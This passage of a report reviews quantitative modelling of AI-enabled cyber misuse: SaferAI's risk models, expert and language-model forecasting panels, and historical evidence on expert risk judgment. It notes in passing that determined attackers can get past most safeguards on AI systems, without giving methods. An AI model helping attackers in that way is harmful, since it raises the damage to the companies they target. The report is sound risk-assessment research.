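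Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves any tendency that expert has to estimate high or low throughout. In the hospital example, a panellist who was too pessimistic about all three factors could produce a total near $1.8 billion. Mixing values from different experts would make such totals look rarer than they should.

SaferAI's team also had to decide how finely to split each scenario. Small steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody has listed, which an expert judging the whole attack can allow for. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that their combined estimates describe an attack that could not happen.

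The team believes the method would also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but does not claim this for more diffuse harms such as bias or unemployment.

### From test scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues had already tried the fifth step in a pilot study published in March 2025. They chose the stage of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group creates and installs malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The new panel estimated how this chance would change if the group had an AI system able to solve tasks of a given difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. They measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken, which ranged from seven minutes for the easiest of the five chosen tasks to five and a half hours for the hardest.

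Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two people who misunderstood the question. On average, the remaining experts thought that the AI systems of the time would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

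The upper range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest task, the final estimates in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of the other group said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a system that could solve such puzzles would help them greatly. The second group thought that real operations are much messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. One of its members admitted they could not solve the task in four hours, but still expected little benefit to criminals.

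The experts also found the scenario too vague. They asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the task every time or only once. Some suspected that certain puzzles took people a long time because they were tedious rather than hard. Others felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

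The two groups had seen the same test results but disagreed about what those results meant for real attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not settle the disagreement, and they recommend tests that more closely resemble real attacks.

### Nine models of cyber misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the full method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which consists of 40 real software flaws. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to join the panel.

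Those nine people gave estimates for only one of the nine models, which concerned ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of four numbers under the IDEA protocol, so each expert gave 200 numbers in each of two rounds. For the other eight models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. One human specialist then checked its estimates for implausible values.

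In seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI of autumn 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI, with the largest increase for phishing. Expected damage rose further if AI could solve every benchmark task, and the ranges generally widened as AI improved. No factor was the main cause of the increase across the models. All four contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so research on any one of them would not narrow the total much, unlike in the hospital example.

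Expected damage fell with current AI in two risk models, those for espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's written reasons included the possibility that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone lowers an average, as it did in the hospital example. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

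The team could compare human and simulated experts on the one model that both had estimated:

| Smaller-company ransomware model | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | Up to 70% lower |
| Increase in total damage | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |

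Murray and colleagues call the comparison tentatively promising. That seems fair for the probabilities, but the totals depend on all four factors. The only model with human estimates has a possible tenfold gap, which gives little reason to trust the totals in the other eight models.

The experts' estimates also had problems. The simulated totals based on them were so skewed that at least three quarters fell below the average. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

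### What the models leave out

A model can only include routes to harm that somebody thought of. SaferAI favours scenarios based on attacks that have happened before, and its calculations give attacks by unlisted routes zero chance of success. The team replies that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Even if that was right, it applied only to the period to the end of 2026 and didn't address attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. The nine scenarios also don't cover all cybercrime, as the team acknowledges, so their sum isn't the total risk.

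The benchmarks are another weak point. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, yet the risk model with the largest increase was the one for phishing. The language model had to infer skill at writing fraudulent emails from skill at solving hacking problems. SaferAI's team accepts this limitation and wants better tests. It defends benchmarks in general on the grounds that uplift trials can measure only existing AI systems, and that nobody can run a realistic trial with a hostile state's best hackers. A benchmark lets experts consider a future system that solves harder tasks. This is a good reason to use benchmarks where no trial is possible, but it doesn't make the experts' inferences from them more accurate.

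*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defends numerical estimates against the objection that multiplying ten guesses gives a false impression of precision. It argues that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, its builders know they have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any outcome. One of the ransomware models predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. Such a check would still be hard to interpret, because AI and cybercrime are both constantly changing and a rise could have other causes.

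The published ranges are probably also too narrow at the top, because experts gave ranges for average damage, not for the rare attack that costs a thousand times more than usual. SaferAI's team says this probably leads to underestimates and recommends modelling extreme events separately.

If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more criminals will attempt it. The models do not link these two factors, which lowers their estimates. They also assume that companies do not improve their defences in response and that attackers can get round every safeguard on an AI system, which raises the estimates. Murray and colleagues argue that criminals will probably adopt AI faster than defenders do, and that determined attackers can already get past most safeguards. They plan regular updates and suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access to the AI system. Until the models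 include these effects, it is unclear whether the totals are too high or too low.

### Language models as panellists

A human panel with three Delphi rounds typically takes three or four months, and SaferAI needed weeks or months of its experts' time for a single risk model. In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz proposed a faster alternative, Scalable Delphi, in which language models take every role. Five copies of a model play specialists with different backgrounds, and another copy summarises their answers between rounds.

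Nobody knows the true values of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on something they could check. They hid the score of one AI system on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the scores of other systems. These were the results for the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

| Benchmark | Average error of the panels | Average error when guessing the mean of the other scores |
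|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 and 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 4.5 and 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 5.6 and 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

The panels used the evidence they received. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. However, the panellists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a test score from other test scores is also very different from predicting how often criminals will succeed.

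Lorenz and Fritz then gave the panels the questions from three human studies: SaferAI's pilot, its ransomware model, and a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The language models' answers were close to the human medians on most questions where the answer lay near a known baseline. They differed more on distant dates and on open-ended numbers, such as the number of attackers.

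Such agreement can prove little, as the comparison with the pilot shows. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by an average of five percentage points. But the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least 11.6 points from those of the less worried group. If that group was right that puzzles are weak evidence about real attacks, GPT-5.1's estimates repeated the other group's mistake. Language models learn from reports that human experts write and read, so they are likely to share some of the experts' errors.

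They also share errors. On the ransomware questions, different specialist roles on the same model gave first answers only 2.4 points apart, while the same role on different models gave first answers 4.8 points apart. After the panellists saw the summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one panellist answering five times than to five panellists, and their final agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

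### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses language models to forecast catastrophes directly, without a risk model. Every week, several leading models each search the web, read sources and give probabilities with a short explanation. AIRO launched in September 2026 with four models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro), and its dashboard reports the median of their probabilities.

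| AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | Language models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Each model also forecast how fast AI will improve over the next six months. When the estimates were based on progress at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, the combined estimate for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

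The Forecasting Research Institute cites ForecastBench, its test of forecasts on questions that later resolve, as grounds for trusting these figures. In July 2026 it announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The questions cover data such as share prices and conflict records, as well as events on public forecasting websites. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

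The systems it named as matching superforecasters came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. All four models in the risk forecast come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the result is stronger evidence about what AI can do than about this panel. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a specialist workshop, adds that ForecastBench does not yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

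Comparing the two columns in the table cannot show which is more accurate, because nobody has checked the human experts' long-range forecasts either. Even a close match would be weak evidence, because the language models can find the human panel's published figures when they search the web.

Language models are more clearly useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. On one question in the ransomware study, both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels estimated ransoms below the level without AI. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. The panellists' written reasoning showed that most of them had multiplied the two to get $165,000, but the question was about the amount paid by those who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Organisers could run a check like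 this before they invite human experts, and save the workshop for disagreements that clearer wording cannot resolve.

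## How experts' risk judgments compare with measured hazards in older technologies

Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe until the forecast period ends. But officials have counted deaths from older hazards such as cars, surgery and floods, and since the 1970s psychologists have used these counts to test how well people judge risks.

### Judged causes of death

The best-known test involved only lay people. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) chose 41 causes of death in the United States. These ranged from smallpox, with no deaths there since 1949, to heart disease, with about 740,000 a year. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed people in town. Participants chose the more likely cause of death in each pair and estimated how many times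 more likely it was.

The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups could usually pick the commoner cause if it killed at least twice as many people, but they made some spectacular mistakes:

| Pair | Commoner cause | Students who chose it | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or all accidents | Stroke, by 1.85 times | 20% | Accidents, by 25 times |
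| Lightning or botulism | Lightning, by 52 times | 37% | Botulism, by 3.3 times |
| Asthma or tornadoes | Asthma, by 21 times | 42% | Tornadoes, by 2.8 times |
| Motor vehicles or diabetes | Motor vehicles, by 1.4 times | 99% | Motor vehicles, by 356 times |

In another experiment, students estimated the number of deaths a year from each cause. Their average estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the official figures on a logarithmic scale. Yet they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed 15 times as many. They also thought cancer killed about twice as many people as heart disease, when heart disease killed more than twice as many as cancer. The correlation was high because the true figures varied by a factor of more than 800,000, so anybody who knew that heart disease kills more people than fireworks would get much of the order right.

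Lichtenstein and colleagues explained many of the errors by "availability", the tendency to judge an event as common if examples come easily to mind. Participants overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated undramatic ones, and warning them about this did not help. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up study of two American newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's overestimates were larger for causes that the newspapers reported more often. The newspapers may have misled their readers, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about.

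### Experts and lay people rate 30 activities

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how lay people and experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, swimming and vaccinations. The raters were students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a community club and 15 experts. Each gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky.

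The team found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items and compared them with each group's average ratings:

| Group | Correlation between rated risk and annual deaths |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 |
| Community club | 0.56 |
| Students | 0.50 |

The groups disagreed most about nuclear power. The students and the League members rated it the riskiest item, while the experts placed it much lower. The experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

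*Rating the Risks* suggests that the expert and lay ratings in the table differ because the groups defined "risk" differently, rather than because the lay groups knew less. The experts took it to mean deaths a year, while the lay groups took it to mean something broader. To find out what, the team asked everyone to rate the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. The nine largely reduced to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

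Nuclear power scored at or near the worst extreme on almost all nine characteristics. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people found them familiar and did not dread them. The team could predict the students' and League members' average risk ratings almost perfectly from how much they dreaded each activity, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics predicted the experts' risk ratings.

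Expectations about disasters mattered most for nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident, with odds of two million to one against it in any year with 100 reactors running. The lay groups therefore disagreed with the experts about the facts of how bad an accident could be, as well as expressing a dislike of radiation.

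Two panellists asked to rate "risk" can agree on the number of deaths and still give very different ratings if only one of them counts dread as part of risk.

### How much the 0.92 proves

The experts' correlation of 0.92 falls far short of proving that experts see risks as they really are, though it has often been cited as proof. The ratings had no unit, so they could show only how many times riskier an expert thought one activity was than another, such as surgery compared with swimming. An expert who believed that every activity killed a hundred times as many people as it does could have given the same ratings.

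The death figures also varied in quality. Officials had counted deaths from handguns and air crashes, but the figures for nuclear power came from experts' calculations about accidents that nobody had observed. The people who rated the risks may have shared the errors of those who made the calculations.

The expert group included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist, as Rae and Alexander (2017) note in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert judgment in safety engineering. No single member could have had specialist knowledge of all 30 activities. Rae and Alexander add that critics blamed the vague task, the small number of items that produced most of the disagreement, and differences between the groups in age, sex and education. If men worry less than women about nuclear power, for example, an expert group with more men will give lower ratings even if its members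 have no special knowledge of reactors.

Rowe and Wright's *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001) examined all nine studies that had by then compared experts with the public. It found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public, or even differently. But most of the studies had no correct answers to compare the judgments with, so they could not test whether experts were more accurate.

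The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg disputed both parts of the original account. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he rejects the idea that a few risk assessors could be experts on so many kinds of hazard. Later studies of people who were experts on the hazard in question found that their judgments depended on much the same factors as the public's. Their ratings differed from the public's only for some risks. Nuclear engineers rated nuclear power as much less risky than the public did, but gave the same rating as the public to radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. Food experts likewise gave low ratings to risks they were responsible for, and rated others as the public did.

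That pattern may arise because responsibility makes people complacent, or because of what experts know. Radon does cause lung cancer, for example, so a radiation specialist has no reason to dismiss the risk. Sjöberg's studies cannot separate the two explanations without an independent measure of each risk.

Sjöberg also thinks dread is overrated as an explanation of perceived risk. The near-perfect predictions in *Rating the Risks* concerned group averages, in which individual differences cancel out. For individuals, the original factors explain only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk. Sjöberg suspects that people often dread something because they think it risky, rather than the other way around, and reports that a sense of "tampering with nature" accounts for part of what researchers had attributed to dread. These are good objections to the theory of why people worry, but they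 don't change the simpler finding that lay ratings follow annual deaths only loosely.

### Underwriters, doctors and toxicologists

A fairer test would give experts a task from their own job, ask for frequencies instead of "risk", and score the answers. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) did this with insurance underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price. The underwriters and a group of students estimated how likely people were to die from various conditions.

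The underwriters did only slightly better on several measures. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying from a condition and underestimated how much more deadly some conditions are than others, but they ranked the conditions quite well. Rae and Alexander point out that underwriters regularly see the statistics the study tested them on, so this small advantage is about the best result experts could hope for.

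An earlier study found a clearer difference in accuracy between doctors and students. Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates about the risks of several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate, though they still overestimated the risks. In both groups, people who had met more patients with a disease rated its risk higher. Experience can be a biased sample, because hospital specialists see the worst cases and not the people who recovered at home.

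Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave written cases to 553 people working in American primary care (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). Nine in ten were doctors, and about half were still in training. For each case, participants estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research.

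| Suspected disease | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

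Every estimate was too high. Morgan and colleagues put the typical error at a factor of two to ten, but several errors in the table are larger. The median estimate for breast cancer was the same before and after a negative mammogram. Fully trained doctors made much the same errors as trainees. The cases were on paper, and doctors might judge real patients better, but 73% said they would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia after a negative X-ray.

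One question needed no medical knowledge. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? Of 1,000 people tested, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive, so the answer is

1 / (1 + 50) = 2%

The median answer was 95%, so some of the errors in the table are probably mistakes in reasoning about chance rather than about medicine. A panel of specialists in any field might make them.

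Toxicologists have a harder task than doctors because they often have to infer a chemical's effects on people from its effects on rats. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and found them sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict effects on human health. Their views also differed depending on whether they worked in industry, universities or government. They could not all have been right, though the survey did not measure their accuracy. A chemical company and a regulator could each assemble a panel of qualified toxicologists and get different answers without anyone being dishonest.

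### Ranges that are too narrow

An expert whose best guess is wrong can still be useful if the range around it is wide enough to include the true value, but people's ranges are often too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* reviews experiments in which people of various backgrounds gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside these ranges between 20% and 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

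Two civil engineers, Hynes and Vanmarcke, tested seven internationally known specialists in soil mechanics. Each specialist predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way, and gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the specialists had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen in only one of 128 such tests on average.

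Rae and Alexander, drawing on Lin and Bier's 2008 study of expert overconfidence, suggest that experts may be overconfident because they overestimate how useful their special information is for forecasting. They also report that experts give narrower ranges than lay people even when the experts are no more accurate, so a panel organiser who takes a narrow range as a sign of knowledge will trust the wrong people.

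Experts also overlook causes that are missing from what they are shown. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave students a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to that branch. Students who saw a version without three of the main branches should have raised the figure to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but they only about doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. A panel judging a risk model that omits a route to disaster is likewise unlikely to allow for the gap.

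### The Space Shuttle

Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the craft and everyone on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that people at NASA put the chance of such a loss anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones.

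| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About one in a million |

The shuttle's flight record practically rules out the managers' figure. It is weaker evidence for the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, because two losses in 135 flights would be unsurprising at any constant rate between roughly 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. Hindsight may also have influenced the engineers, since Feynman asked them soon after Challenger exploded. Counting only the 110 flights after Challenger removes that problem. A rate of 1 in 100 predicts 1.1 losses in those flights, and there was one, when Columbia broke up in 2003.

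Engineers and managers worked for the same organisation and could have read the same reports, but the managers also had to defend the programme's budget and schedule, which may be why their estimates were so inaccurate. Feynman harshly criticised the reasoning behind such figures. Rae and Alexander quote the remark that "Engineering Judgement" at NASA "just means they're going to make up numbers".

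### Nuclear core melts

For nuclear power, the comparison depends on what one counts. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The world's power reactors had together run for about 20,000 reactor-years by 2025, so the study's figure implies about one core melt by then. Here are four ways to count what happened, using round numbers:

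| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors cooled by ordinary water: Three Mile Island (1979) | 1 | About 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Major accidents worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) | 3 | About 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same accidents, counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima | 5 | About 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
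| The same, plus partial melts in early or experimental designs at Fermi 1 (1966), Lucens (1969) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 9 | About 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

All four frequencies are three to nine times the study's, but they don't necessarily refute it. The study analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Counting only American reactors of the type studied leaves one accident, Three Mile Island. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22% chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years. On the worldwide count, the chance of three or more separate accidents at that rate would be 8%.

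At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors at once, so counting three meltdowns counts one event three times. But leaving the accident out because a tsunami caused it would excuse the weakness that critics had pointed to in the 1970s. Slovic and colleagues describe the difficulty of allowing for "common-mode failures", in which backup systems that should be independent all fail for the same unexpected reason. An analyst who multiplies the backups' failure rates as if they were independent underestimates the risk.

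In 1978, before any of these major accidents, the Lewis Committee reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much. The average frequencies are also not fixed, since operators changed their equipment and training after each accident.

A core melt also does not necessarily harm the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The number of melts is therefore weak evidence about the study's two-million-to-one odds against an accident with 3,300 prompt deaths, and no realistic amount of experience could confirm odds that long.

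John Holdren, a physicist and critic of nuclear power, gave a more general reason to distrust very small probabilities. An analysis of something as complex as a reactor may contain a serious error, and the chance of this can be much larger than the probability the analysis produces. Suppose a team calculates that an accident has a one-in-a-million chance each year. There is a 1% chance that the team has overlooked something important, in which case the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is

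0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

That is 11 times the team's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

### When experts learn to judge well

Some experts are very good at judging what will happen. James Shanteau's 1992 review of expert performance listed weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters as performing well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers as performing badly. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the successful intuitions of people such as firefighters, largely agreed on why performance differs. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that such expertise develops only under particular conditions.

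One condition is a stable setting. Helm, McCormick and Reyna, summarising Kahneman and Klein, call an environment "valid" if there are reliable links between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next. The expert also has to learn those links, which takes a lot of practice with prompt and clear feedback. A baker finds out within an hour, every day, whether the dough was ready, but an engineer who estimates the chance of a core melt may go a whole career without learning whether the estimate was accurate.

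Here is how the cases in this section compare. The middle columns are rough judgments, since nobody measured how much feedback each group received.

| Judgment | Stable links? | Frequent, prompt feedback? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters on death rates | Yes | They see statistics often, but rarely learn how their own estimates turned out | Slightly better than students |
| Doctors on diagnoses | Mostly | They hear about missed illnesses more than unnecessary treatment | Better than students on disease risks, but far too high on written cases |
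| Toxicologists on animal studies | Disputed | Rarely, as harm may take decades to appear | Not scored, but sharply divided |
| Soil specialists on embankments | Yes | Rarely, because they build embankments not to fail | All seven ranges missed |
| NASA staff on Shuttle losses | Partly, as the craft and procedures changed | Two losses in 30 years | From roughly right to more than 1,000 times too low |
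| Nuclear engineers on core melts | Partly | A few accidents in half a century | Probably several times too low |

None of these groups fully met both conditions, and none did very well. The doctors may even have learned the wrong lesson from their feedback. A patient who takes antibiotics for an infection they never had will probably get better, and the doctor will count this as a correct diagnosis.

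The conditions don't explain everything. Mechanics learn quickly why a car wouldn't start, yet they overlooked missing branches almost as badly as students, perhaps because their job is to find the fault in one car, not to estimate how common each fault is. The weather forecasters whom Brier studied in 1950 saw the outcome the next day but still gave probabilities of rain that were much too high. Feedback may improve probability estimates only if someone writes them down and scores them.

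Rae and Alexander argue that experts can sometimes do without past examples if they understand the mechanism. A structural engineer can calculate whether a new bridge will hold a given load before anyone builds it. This works best when a few physical laws from a single field decide the outcome, and worst when it is unclear what the calculation should include. They contrast estimating how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet with predicting how governments will respond.

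Many safety-critical systems have target failure rates too low for any test to demonstrate, even under the least demanding standard. The engineers who judge these systems will therefore never learn whether they were right. Rae and Alexander conclude that when these experts state a tiny probability of failure, they are in practice endorsing the design and the care that went into it, rather than estimating the remaining risk.

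## How experts' judgments about AI compare with measured results

Researchers can check three kinds of judgment about AI: what AI systems can do (capability), how much they help a person do something harmful (uplift), and how much harm follows. High capability does not guarantee uplift, and uplift does not guarantee more harm. For example, an app might pass the written exam for locksmiths, but burglars who use it may still fumble with the tools. Even if they open more locks, householders may fit better ones.

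Experts' record so far differs across the three:

| | Checks so far | Experts' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | About a dozen forecasts of test results, many of them for related skills | Mostly too low |
| Uplift | One large laboratory trial whose result specialists predicted in advance | Too high |
| Harm | Forecasts of cybercrime losses, the earliest of them for 2026 | Not yet known |

### Short-term questions from the 2022 tournament

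The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, also included questions with near deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
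|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely event is weak evidence against a forecast, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, but four out of four is stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500. But a single burst of progress could produce all four, so the joint chance could be as high as each group's lowest figure, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists. The results therefore favour the specialists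 by about 65 to one if the outcomes are independent, and by only about four to one if they are as closely linked as possible.

The specialists' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The median specialist forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to optimism about technology in general.

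Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

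The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A formula that always predicts no catastrophe will be right until one happens, so the formulas' success on these questions is no reason to rely on them for rare disasters.

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the tournament's data do not support the conclusion that they also underestimated the danger when they gave extinction through AI a 0.38% chance. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest link, and a person can be wrong about the speed of AI progress but right about its consequences. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general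 intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and specialists at 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A later set of forecasts came much closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, not as an expert panel, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

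| Measure | Starting value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
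| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off for Cybench, a hacking test that SaferAI uses in its models to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what they thought companies would publish as well as how capable they expected AI to be.

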